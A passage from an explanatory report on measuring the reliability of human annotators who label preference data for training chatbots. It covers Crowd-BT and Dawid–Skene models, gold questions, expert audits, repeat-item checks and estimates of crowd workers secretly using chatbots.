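A perfect annotator has a *q*ₖ of 1. Someone who clicks at random has a *q*ₖ of 0.5, and the formula then gives 0.5 whatever the answers' scores are, so that person's labels don't affect the scores. Someone who misreads the instructions and reverses every label has a *q*ₖ of 0, and Crowd-BT flips those labels back and uses them. As in Dawid and Skene's method, the fitting alternates between estimating the answers' scores and estimating the annotators' reliabilities.

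Liu and colleagues' careful-share model assumes, as before, careful judgment on a fraction η of the items and a coin toss on the rest. If a fraction *p* of careful people would prefer answer A, then

$$P(\text{label} = A) = \eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If *p* is 80% and the careful share η is 0.5, the annotator chooses A 65% of the time. The two models are mathematically the same for anyone better than random, with η = 2*q* − 1, so a *q* of 0.9 corresponds to a careful share of 0.8. They differ for annotators worse than random, because the careful share cannot go below zero and so cannot describe someone who reverses labels.

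The formula also shows why close pairs are of little use for judging annotators. If careful annotators choose A 55% of the time, one who picks at random still chooses it 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that careful and careless work look statistically similar in a dataset full of such pairs. Votes alone cannot separate carelessness from divided opinion, so a laboratory that wants to estimate η needs a second source of information, such as expert audits or repeated items.

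Both models assume that an annotator is as reliable on easy pairs as on hard ones. That assumption fits someone who clicks without reading, but not someone who reads closely and lacks expertise. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses an alternative model in which reliability multiplies the gap between the two responses' scores. On a pair where a perfect annotator would choose A 99% of the time, someone with a *q* of 0.7 in Crowd-BT chooses A 70% of the time, while someone with a multiplier of 0.4 in the alternative model chooses it 86% of the time. When a perfect annotator would choose A 80% of the time, the two rates are almost the same, at 62% and 64%, so easy pairs are needed to distinguish inattention from lack of skill.

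### How much the models help on crowd data

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on reading difficulty, using 12,728 comparisons of text passages by 624 crowd workers. Experts had already graded the documents, which allowed the researchers to check the rankings. Plain Bradley–Terry put 68.2% of the document pairs in the right order, and Crowd-BT 69.8%. Taking a majority vote on each pair first put only 66.9% in the right order.

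Shejole and colleagues compared eight methods, some with reliability parameters and some without, on a version of the same reading data and on a much larger set in which workers picked the older of two faces. On the reading data, Crowd-BT was again about two points better than plain Bradley–Terry. On the faces, plain Bradley–Terry scored 79.0% and the best method 79.2%. The gain on faces was probably small because the dataset's makers had already removed workers who failed on obvious pairs. When the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers, the methods without reliability parameters got much worse and those with them held up better. A laboratory that already screens its annotators should expect a gain closer to the one on faces than to the one with simulated spammers.

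### Two estimates for the same 227 people

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026) is the most direct application to chatbot training. Huang, Zong and colleagues ran Dawid and Skene's method with three labels (A is better, B is better, and a tie) on MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators. Each annotator's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries in their confusion matrix, which are the probabilities that the annotator gives the right label when the true label is A, B or a tie.

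The mean score was 0.646, and most annotators fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Someone who ignored the items would score one third, and someone who always picked the better answer but never declared a tie could score at most 0.667, so the mean does not imply that annotators were right 65% of the time. A few annotators scored below 0.4, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to these people having labeled too few pairs for the method to estimate their ability.

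The researchers then trained models on the inferred labels, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. They tested the models on benchmarks in which another language model compares the trained model's answers with a reference model's. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model, trained with DPO, the win rate adjusted for answer length rose from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, it rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. But Qwen2.5 7B fell slightly on Arena-Hard, from 78.2% to 77.1%. With SimPO, a variant of DPO, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 73.1% to 80.1%.

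Most of the improvement came from the estimated labels. Llama's length-adjusted rate was still 37.5% without the extra weighting, but it was 35.8% without the reliability estimation, almost the same as with ordinary DPO. The estimation also changed which pairs were used for training. It classed 29% of MultiPref as ties, compared with 12% under an ordinary vote, and the researchers dropped ties before training. This left 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177, so part of the gain may come simply from leaving out contested pairs.

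Huang and colleagues tried a simpler filter, dropping labels that annotators had marked as unsure. It helped less, but it removed only 4% of the labels, so it was not an equal test. For HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators, Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for a person, and most of the scores still improved. They found systematic differences between the positions, which may carry some information about reliability. Still, since the method worked without knowing who gave which label, much of its success may come from something other than identifying reliable annotators.

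Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimated reliability for the same 227 annotators while training the language model. Their method compares each label with the model's current preference. Suppose the model gives the recorded preference a 20% probability. If the annotator's estimated reliability is 0.9, the probability that the label is correct is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 69\%$$

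For an annotator with a reliability of 0.6, the probability that the label is correct is only 27%. The annotator's reliability estimate is then updated toward the average of these probabilities across their labels, and the model learns less from doubtful labels.

Most of Cao and colleagues' annotators scored near 1, with a tail of lower scores, whereas Huang and colleagues' mean was 0.646. Part of the difference comes from the scale, since Cao and colleagues used no tie category. Part comes from the starting value, which ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 in their tests; higher starting values pushed most final scores closer to 1. The model was also learning from the labels it was used to check, which probably made many of them look correct. These scores can help rank annotators within one analysis, but a vendor could not sensibly write a score from either study into a contract as a person's accuracy.

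Training on MultiPref with this method raised Llama's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%. On another dataset, where the researchers treated all the labels as coming from a single annotator, Llama gained 3.3 points and another small model, Mistral 7B, gained 7. So the method can help by treating individual labels as uncertain, even without distinguishing between annotators. Mistral's 7-point gain came with a starting reliability of 0.9, while starting values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave gains of only two or three points.

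### Estimating attention from users' choices

Chatbot companies also ask ordinary users to choose between two answers. They cannot easily give users test questions or make them label anything twice, and each user writes different prompts. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating the two answers with models of unequal ability. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while a careless one should choose each model's answer about half the time.

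This is the careful-share model with one change. In place of the preference split on each pair, it uses μ, the rate at which attentive users prefer the stronger model over all prompts:

$$P(\text{user } j \text{ chooses the stronger model}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

To estimate how often a user pays attention, the company has to know μ, the probability that an attentive user chooses the stronger model. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be attentive on every prompt if μ is 0.6, or attentive on a fifth of the prompts and guessing at random on the rest if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest measuring μ by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples.

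One test of the idea used 400 simulated users with 50 labels each, and a reward model stood in for the users' careful judgment. When the stronger model won 74% of careful comparisons, keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version from 60% to 64%. When the two answers came from the same model, attentive and careless users looked alike and filtering had no effect. Filtering on the users' true attentiveness, which is known only in a simulation, would have raised the rate from 59% to 67%.

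The simulation leaves out the hardest case for this method, attentive users with different tastes. All its attentive users shared the preferences of one reward model. A real user who reads everything but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless.

### Where the estimates fail

The reliability numbers in these methods have different scales and depend on different links between one annotator's work and another's.

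| Method | Score for random guessing | What connects the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | No single score; every row of the matrix is the same | Several people label the same item |
| Crowd-BT | 0.5 | The same answers recur in different pairs |
| Huang and colleagues | 1/3 | Several people label the same pair |
| Cao and colleagues | 0.5 | The language model in training |
| Cai and Li | 0 | A known difference between two models |

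Sparse data weakens all of these models. Even with a perfect answer key, 20 labels from someone who is right 70% of the time would give an estimate of their accuracy with a standard error of about ten percentage points. Without a key, the uncertainty is larger. One of Shejole and colleagues' simulations kept the total at 25,000 comparisons and varied the number of workers from 500 to 8,000. As the average fell from 50 comparisons per worker to about three, every method did worse, and Crowd-BT deteriorated faster than their own method. The usual remedy is to pull estimates for people with few labels toward a typical value, which avoids absurd scores but gives a newcomer roughly the same score as everyone else.

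Dawid and Skene's method has nothing to compare when each item has only one label. This is common in preference data because a second label costs as much as a new pair. A reward model trained on everyone's labels can still be used to check each person against the rest. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated experts who judged simulated robots. Each expert labeled a separate set of pairs, and the method learned a trust value for each expert along with the reward. Positive values meant trusting the expert, values near zero meant ignoring them, and negative values meant reversing their labels.

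That arrangement works only if the reward model is roughly right. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the fit to the data unchanged, as taking the negative square root did in the three-annotator example. In synthetic tests, Hosseini and colleagues recovered the correct sign about 99% of the time when reliable experts were in the majority. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could similarly lead their method to put high confidence in wrong labels.

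Crowd-BT can rank items almost backwards when the majority of annotators are wrong. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, where annotators were right only a third of the time on average, it ordered just 10.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 17.1% for plain Bradley–Terry. The reversed ranking still fitted the data well. When the researchers first tested each annotator on five pairs with known answers and used the results as starting values, Crowd-BT's accuracy rose to 89.7%.

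Paid annotators are unlikely to be wrong about most things, but many of them may share a bias or a tool. Suppose the second and third of the three annotators described earlier copy their labels from the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time. They agree with each other on every item and with the careful first annotator on 66%. The formula at the start of this section gives the two copiers an accuracy of 100% and the careful annotator 66%. These estimates are wrong because the formula assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Some models allow for particular biases, such as a preference for whichever answer appears on the left, but someone has to identify the bias first.

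### Separate rewards for people who disagree

All these methods also assume one underlying preference that annotators report with more or less error. Huang and colleagues write that they use this preference to summarize conflicting labels, not to force a single correct answer on every pair. But like filtering by agreement, the methods penalize annotators who consistently hold a minority view.

Models that can reverse labels may even count a consistent minority's preferences as support for the majority. Suppose 80 annotators always prefer the warmer of two answers and 20 always prefer the brisker one. Crowd-BT, which was designed to recover usable data from confused or malicious workers, would give the 20 a *q* near zero and count their labels as votes for warmth.

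Fitting one ordinary reward model to everyone's labels has the same problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this pooling as standard practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the resulting model can act as a "hidden social welfare function", meaning that it determines whose preferences count without anyone openly making that decision.

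An alternative is to give each group its own reward function. If *w*ₖ₉ is the probability that annotator *k* belongs to group *g*, and *P*₉ is that group's Bradley–Terry probability of preferring A, then

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sum_g w_{kg} P_g(A \succ B)$$

The fitting again alternates, this time between guessing which group each annotator belongs to and learning what each group prefers. In the example, one reward function would favor warmth and the other brevity. The vote on any single pair would be 80–20 with or without two groups, so the evidence for two groups is that the same 20 people dissent every time. If different people dissented each time, it would look more like carelessness or unsettled opinion.

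Another approach gives each annotator a personal adjustment to a shared reward:

$$r_k(x,y) = r(x,y) + u_k \cdot f(x,y)$$

Here *f* is a list of measurable features, such as length and warmth, and *u*ₖ is how much more or less than average the annotator likes each one. Reliability can also vary by subject. Hosseini and colleagues describe earlier work in which an annotator's estimated expertise depends on the question, so a nurse's judgments could count for more on medicine than on programming.

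These models need more labels per person than a single reliability score does, because they estimate several numbers for each annotator, and twenty labels are too few to estimate even one well. A laboratory that finds two groups of annotators still has to decide whether to train on one group's reward, average the two, or build a model that adapts to its user.

A separate reward function also doesn't show that a group's preference is genuine. A model that gave the two annotators who copied from a chatbot their own reward function would fit them very well.

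## Gold questions, expert audits and repeated items

Majority voting cannot detect when most annotators are wrong. In the Crowd-BT simulations, five test pairs with known answers were enough to put a nearly backwards ranking the right way round. Vendors similarly check human annotators by comparing their labels with known answers, an expert's opinion, or their own earlier labels for the same items.

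### Where the known answers come from

A gold question is an item with a known answer, mixed into ordinary work to test the annotator. In mathematics, researchers can write the answers themselves. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI had labelers judge each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. Researchers first marked which steps in a set of test problems a labeler could reasonably call incorrect. Labelers then had to complete 30 of these problems before the main phase, and OpenAI admitted only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The main phase ran in ten rounds, each with 10 to 20 more test problems given to labelers at random. OpenAI used the results to remove labelers whose work had declined too much and to write teaching material about common mistakes.

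Preference work seldom has such definite answers, so researchers often build items in which one answer is plainly bad. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of language models that grade other models, used answers written to earn low ratings on a particular quality. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a preference dataset from 3,603 people in five countries, hired through a vendor. These annotators were told to follow their own opinions, so no answer could be wrong as a matter of taste. The test items therefore had only one relevant response. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other responses might be a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a Mediterranean cruise.

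A third source is an existing reward model. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) score unlabeled pairs with a reward model and keep those where its preference is most certain. Human experts can then remove bad choices. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, among the 10% of pairs where it was most certain, the reward model matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time. This is much cheaper than asking experts to search for clear cases, but if the reward model has learned to favor long answers, the answer key will have the same bias.

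Scoring is simple when the annotator chooses between two answers, but ratings need some tolerance. For one part of the *Play Favorites* data, experts rated each item three times, and an annotator's rating counted as accurate if it fell anywhere from the lowest to the highest of the three. That allows for reasonable differences, but if the experts rated an answer 2, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, four of the five possible ratings would pass.

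Published research seldom mentions these checks. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that, of papers in which people evaluated long machine-written texts, only 6% reported filtering data with steps such as attention checks, and 22% reported any procedure to ensure annotation quality. Those are academic papers, and vendors may well check more.

### What a score on ten questions shows

Suppose a vendor inserts ten gold questions and requires eight correct answers. If an annotator gets each question right with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

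$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k} q^k (1-q)^{10-k}$$

An annotator with 90% accuracy passes 93% of the time, and one with 70% accuracy passes 38% of the time. If gold answers are certain and all errors come from random guessing, accuracy is (1 + η)/2, where η is the careful share, the fraction of items that the annotator judges attentively. The two annotators' careful shares are then 0.8 and 0.4, so more than a third of annotators who guess on 60% of items would pass.

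With 50 questions and a pass mark of 40, the required score is still 80%, but the test separates the two annotators much better.

| | 10 questions, pass mark 8 | 50 questions, pass mark 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with 90% accuracy who fail | 7% | 1% |
| Annotators with 70% accuracy who pass | 38% | 8% |
| Coin-tossers who pass | 5% | Almost none |
| Share of failures who have 90% accuracy, if they make up 80% of the pool and the rest have 70% | 31% | 4% |

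The bottom row, which matters most to the annotators, shows that in a mostly good workforce, nearly a third of the people who fail the short test are good annotators who were unlucky. Repeating the test makes this worse. If a vendor gives a fresh ten-question test every week of a six-week contract and dismisses anyone who fails once, it will lose 35% of the annotators who are 90% accurate. Judging annotators on their total score over the six weeks would be fairer and use the same number of questions.

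Even shorter tests are common. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a project on hate speech in German TikTok comments, annotators had to pass at least 80% of the attention checks in a qualification test. One person was excluded after passing two out of three. With three checks, someone who passes each one 90% of the time would fall below the threshold 27% of the time.

The number of gold questions needed depends partly on how many labels a worker provides. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb from earlier research on estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price. The rule sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels the worker provides. A worker who provides 100 labels would get 10 gold questions, or 10% of the work, while one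 who provides 2,500 would get 50, or 2%. A vendor can therefore justify the longer test only for workers who stay long enough to provide many labels.

A few test questions per person can be enough to measure a group's pass rate precisely. In Community Alignment's training phase, each annotator did ten tasks, and 9.4% of all tasks were attention tests, or about one per person. The team removed individuals who failed two or more. It also divided annotators into groups of 500 from one country and language, and kept each group in training until it had passed at least 85% of its tests. Each group would take about 470 tests, enough to measure its pass rate with a standard error of less than two percentage points.

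### Realistic and openly instructed checks

Survey researchers often use questions that tell respondents what to answer, such as "Please select the first option". These are easy to write and have one clearly correct answer, but respondents can easily recognize them. Liu and colleagues tested whether realistic gold questions work better. They recruited 90 annotators on Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and asked them to choose the safer of two answers in nine tasks. Two of the tasks were gold questions, and annotators who got both right earned a bonus.

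The two gold questions came from a public safety dataset, and a reward model had assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to the right answer for each. Half of the annotators saw them unaltered. For the other half, the researchers added a sentence saying that the question was an attention check and naming the response to select. The remaining seven tasks were the same for everyone and also had fairly clear answers, so accuracy on them could measure the quality of ordinary work.

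| Type of check | Accuracy on the other tasks: passed both checks | Accuracy on the other tasks: failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Openly instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that realistic questions are better at identifying good annotators. This is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it. With 45 people in each half and seven tasks per person, the difference between the two gaps was four points, with a standard error of roughly five. The test was also very short, with only two questions, so someone guessing at random would pass the realistic version one time in four.

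The instructed checks also tested whether annotators read the whole prompt, which is slightly different from testing how carefully they compared the answers. The researchers chose the required response at random, so the added sentence sometimes told people to select the more harmful answer, against the general instruction to pick the safer one. An annotator who missed that sentence would then fail even after a careful comparison.

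Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for gold questions from their theoretical model, and the experiment was meant to illustrate the second:

- **High certainty.** Close calls barely distinguish careful annotators from guessers. If 80% of careful people prefer answer A, a fully careful annotator scores only 80% on such questions. At 99%, the difference from a coin-tosser is much larger.
- **Ordinary format.** Gold questions should look like the rest of the work. Otherwise annotators can save their effort for the tests, and their scores will not reflect how they treat everything else.

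A gold question should have a definite answer and look like an ordinary item, but it is hard to meet both criteria because ordinary preference pairs are often close calls. The cruise-and-recipe test has a definite answer, but an annotator would easily recognize it as a test.

### Expert audits

In an expert audit, an expert checks a random sample of finished work, so the items are as realistic as possible. When labels can be right or wrong, the main problem is sample size. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, calculate that if 5% of the labels in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, inspecting 100 labels gives an estimate of 5% plus or minus 4 percentage points. Inspecting 200 narrows the margin to 2.75 points.

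One recommended method is acceptance sampling, which the US military first used to check equipment on delivery. The buyer decides only whether to accept a batch, without estimating its error rate. It chooses an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and how often it will tolerate rejecting a good batch or accepting a bad one. In the version that usually needs the fewest inspections, an expert checks items one at a time and stops as soon as the number of errors is clearly high enough to reject the batch or low enough to accept it.

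Klie and colleagues simulated this on CoNLL-2003, a dataset of sentences with labeled names, in which 6.4% of sentences contain an error. With limits of 2% and 5%, the expert had to inspect about 98 sentences on average to reach a decision. Estimating the error rate to within two percentage points would have taken at least 288. The method needs more items when the true rate lies between the limits. On a film-review dataset with 2% errors and limits of 1% and 3%, it needed 462 items on average.

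These figures are for judging a delivery, not individual annotators, because a sample of 100 labels from a batch by 300 annotators contains, on average, only one label for every three annotators. Preference labels are also harder to audit, because the expert and a careful annotator may prefer different answers.

Liu and colleagues analyzed this case in *How Humans Help LLMs*, the earlier paper by largely the same team. Suppose a fraction *p* of careful people would prefer answer A, and the expert prefers it with probability *p*ₑ. They define

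$$c = 4\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

This is 1 when all careful people and the expert are certain to choose the same answer, and 0 when either opinion is evenly split. It is negative when the expert leans the other way. If *c̄* is the average of *c* over all the pairs, an annotator with careful share η agrees with the expert with probability

$$P(\text{agree with expert}) = \frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2}$$

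Close calls make *c̄* small, so the careful share has little effect on agreement. If careful people and the expert both lean 80–20 toward the same answer on every pair, *c̄* is 4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36. With *c̄* at 0.2, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert on 60% of pairs, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees on 58%.

A laboratory could easily misread such a small change, because it has to know *c̄* to convert agreement into a careful share. If *c̄* were 0.16 instead of 0.2, a fully careful annotator would also agree 58% of the time. A slightly harder set of pairs, or an expert with slightly unusual tastes, would therefore look exactly like carelessness.

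Liu and colleagues estimated how many items an expert would have to inspect to distinguish a fully careful annotator from a less careful one. On three of four datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), it took 100 to 500 items per annotator to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its preferences are clear. They point out that if an annotator labels 1,000 items a week, a weekly audit would cover a few hundred of them. A company that could afford that much expert time could have the experts do the labeling instead, but it would then need a way to assess the experts.

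Those numbers are the minimum for an ideal test, which requires knowing what share of careful people would choose each option in every pair. A laboratory that only counts matches with an expert needs many more items. To distinguish 60% agreement from 58%, with a 10% chance of each type of error, it would need to check about 4,000.

Auditors can avoid some of the problems caused by differences in taste by grading annotators' reasons instead of their choices. Community Alignment's annotators had to explain every preference during training, and auditors rated the explanations in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as low, medium or high quality. At least 85% had to be rated medium or high before a group could move on. In the main phase, the project asked for reasons on 28% of annotations and removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones. Annotators with unusual tastes can pass this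 kind of audit, but it can miss people who choose hastily and then write a good explanation.

### Asking the same person twice

A self-consistency check needs no expert and no answer key. The vendor shows an annotator the same pair twice, some time apart, and sees whether the label repeats. Guesses match half the time. Careful judgments usually match, but people sometimes change their minds, so Liu and colleagues give them a probability of 1 − δ/2, where δ measures how unstable a careful annotator's preferences are. Together these give

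$$P(\text{same label twice}) = \frac{1 + \eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

This formula doesn't include *c̄* because it compares annotators only with themselves. Unusual tastes don't lower the repeat rate, and neither do close calls if the annotator settles them the same way each time. With δ at 0.1, lowering the careful share from 1 to 0.8 reduces the repeat rate from 95% to 86%, whereas the same change moved agreement with an expert by only two points.

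The next table shows roughly how many items each check needs to tell a fully careful annotator from one who guesses on a fifth of the items, again with a one-in-ten chance of either mistake.

| Check | Match rate at η = 1 | Match rate at η = 0.8 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions with certain answers | 100% | 90% | 22 |
| Repeated items, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | About 70 |
| Repeated items, δ = 0.64 | 68% | 64% | About 1,100 |
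| Expert audit, *c̄* = 0.2 | 60% | 58% | About 4,000 |

The value of 0.64 for δ comes from a repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If they were fully attentive both times, δ would be 0.64, and repeated items would be only a modest improvement on an expert audit. Their preferences were probably steadier than this δ implies, because some participants may not have been attentive and they could also answer "about the same", which makes a match less likely. Still, a δ of 0.1 looks optimistic for close pairs. Preferences that people had first called slight were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones.

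People can be much more consistent on other tasks. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals, compared with 52% expected from random rating. Different annotators agreed much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.329 for similarity of meaning and 0.606 for similarity of form. This suggests that each person had a stable standard but that standards differed between people, which is hard to learn from agreement between annotators alone.

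The formula also simplifies attention by treating δ as fixed, although a person who guesses on a fifth of the items the first time will probably guess on a fifth the second time too. If the lapses are independent, both labels are careful on only η² of the items, as with two separate annotators. At a careful share of 0.8, the repeat rate is then 79%, not 86%. The lower rate makes carelessness easier to detect, but a laboratory using the original formula would estimate the annotator's careful share at 0.64 instead of 0.8.

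When an item is repeated, the order of the answers should change, as it did in the similarity study, because someone who always clicks on the left-hand answer will repeat every label if the order stays the same and contradict every one if it is reversed. The gap between the two showings also has to be long enough for the annotator to forget the first label, but short enough that the guidelines haven't changed. Researchers have not agreed on how long to wait, according to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026).

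There is no standard partly because people rarely run the test. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should measure the stability of each annotator's labels as well as agreement between annotators. Harvey and colleagues report that it found 56 papers that did so, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-technology research. Harvey and colleagues also interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. One said of checking your own work, "I don't know that that's ever been done," and another called it "low-hanging fruit".

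### Who passes anyway

Repeated items measure consistency, and bad labels can be perfectly consistent. An annotator who always prefers the longer answer will pass, and so will a saboteur who always picks the worse one. Gold questions would catch the saboteur immediately, but they would catch the first annotator only if the shorter answer were correct on some of them.

An annotator who gives the same label to everything can pass both kinds of test. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a project in which people rated AI-generated images for harm. The researchers noticed that raters who nearly always chose "Not harmful" might pass the attention and inconsistency checks, so they flagged anyone who had chosen it more than 35 times. Before deciding whether to discard a flagged rater's work, they read the rater's comments and checked how long the rater had taken. This manual review is important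 because some people really do find few images harmful.

An annotator who copied every label from a language model would look almost perfect on repeated items, because a model labels more consistently than most people. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labeled 1,000 items twice, and the two sets of labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99. Its agreement with crowd workers was notably lower. Realistic gold questions might not catch the copying either, especially if a reward model chose them for having obvious answers. Reviewers also can't check a preference label for signs of AI writing, because it contains no prose.

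Easy gold questions are similarly weak at catching people who try hard but lack the necessary skill. In the TikTok project, one annotator passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the others on one of the two questions about each comment. The instructions in the checks included the response to select, so passing showed that this person was reading, but not that they understood the task in the same way as everyone else. Two of the people whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said, more generally, that gold items will systematically miss problems if they are not representative of the concept.

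Harder gold questions would test skill better, but their answers are more likely to be wrong. If one of the ten answers in the earlier test's key is wrong, the annotator with 90% accuracy fails 21% of the time instead of 7%, mainly because a correct answer is marked wrong. A vendor can look for such mistakes by checking which gold questions its otherwise best annotators miss. This won't help if the annotators share the misconception of whoever wrote the key.

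Since the checks miss different people, projects often combine them. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting crowdsourced data, describes a project on offensive tweets that did this. Each batch of 40 questions contained one instruction to give a particular response, two repeated tweets and two tweets that the researchers considered clearly offensive or harmless. The team discarded any batch with two or more mistakes on these five questions, which removed 12% of the data. Five questions are too few to judge one batch reliably, but a rough filter may be acceptable if a mistake means losing 40 labels rather than firing someone.

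### When annotators recognize the questions

Gold questions are expensive, so vendors reuse them. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that if the pool is small, workers start to see the same items again and can flag them to each other. An annotator who knows which questions are gold can then get a perfect score by answering those carefully, while guessing on nearly all of their work. Liu and colleagues recommend a pool of a few dozen to a hundred questions, partly for this reason.

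Another remedy is to keep replacing the questions. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) used posts on which all annotators in all the countries had already agreed as hidden checks, starting with posts from a pilot study and switching to newer ones as the work went on. Each annotator received two hidden checks and two explicit instructions, and had to pass all four. This method needs no expert, and the supply of questions grows with the dataset. But unanimous posts are the easy ones, and if everyone in the early rounds made the same mistake, later annotators are checked against that wrong answer.

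Gold questions generated by a program are cheaper still. The program can alter an item with a known answer in a known way, or pair a response with an identical copy to see whether the annotator notices, as the similarity study did. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which generating gold questions this way provided more of them per ordinary question without raising costs. But generated items follow a pattern, which annotators may learn even if they never see the same question twice.

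With visible gold, the test questions are no longer secret, and workers learn after answering whether they were right. Because this feedback also trains them, it matters less if they recognize a gold question. Hettiachchi and colleagues tried visible gold on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowd-work site, where people drew boxes around all the faces in a photograph. They compared five common ways of improving quality, including extra pay for each face, a bonus at the end and splitting up the task, and found that only visible gold helped. Their best version tested people at the start and then at intervals that depended on how they were doing, and it also used warnings and bonuses. It improved the accuracy of the boxes by 7.5% over the ordinary task.

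Feedback on where annotators mark the edges of a face can be correct because the face has actual edges. Feedback on preferences teaches annotators what the laboratory likes. This suits what Coyne calls the extension role, in which annotators apply the laboratory's own judgment, but it makes their labels unreliable as evidence of what other people think.

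## Undisclosed AI use by annotators

An annotator who pastes every task into a chatbot can do well on gold questions and repeated items without judging anything. Clients could get the chatbot's opinion directly, probably for less money, so vendors such as Mercor forbid the practice by contract. Researchers have estimated how common the practice is on crowd platforms, where they recruit people for surveys and small tasks. The main public evidence about vendors' workforces is a news report based on interviews and leaked documents.

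### Estimates from crowd platforms

An early estimate came from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), a study done at EPFL, a Swiss university, about six months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense abstracts from a medical journal. An earlier study had used the same task before ChatGPT existed, which gave them 128 summaries that people had certainly written. They generated another 320 with ChatGPT and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. It was 99% accurate on summaries it had not seen.

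The classifier rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be synthetic. At a threshold of 98% certainty, the number fell to 15 (33%). The often-quoted range of 33–46% reflects only this choice of threshold. Because there were so few summaries, the confidence intervals for the two estimates are wide, together running from 20% to 61%.

The team also logged keystrokes to check the classifier. Workers had typed only five summaries without pasting, and the classifier labeled all five human. This is weak evidence of its accuracy, since a classifier that mislabeled 30% of human-written summaries would still get all five right about one time in six. The pasted summaries are better evidence. Thirteen of them shared less than a tenth of their text with the original abstract, so most of the pasted material had probably come from somewhere else, and the classifier labeled ten of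 those thirteen synthetic.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2023 follow-up on Prolific, which estimated that 33–35% of 168 workers used AI. The paper also describes an attempt to discourage AI use among 720 other workers. Without any discouragement, an estimated 27.6% used AI. Directly asking workers not to use it and showing them the abstract as an image cut this to 15.9%. Asking them to use their "own words" had almost no effect. The direct request also seemed to lower quality, because even the summaries classified as human kept fewer of the abstract's essential terms.

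Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a more ordinary task, a five-minute survey about drones and privacy that paid $1.25. They collected the answers in July and August 2025 and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. They suspected a participant of using AI if that person did any of the following:

- copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere;
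- pasted text at least once for every open-ended question;
- pasted words from a chatbot's interface, such as "Ask ChatGPT";
- admitted to using AI when asked at the end.

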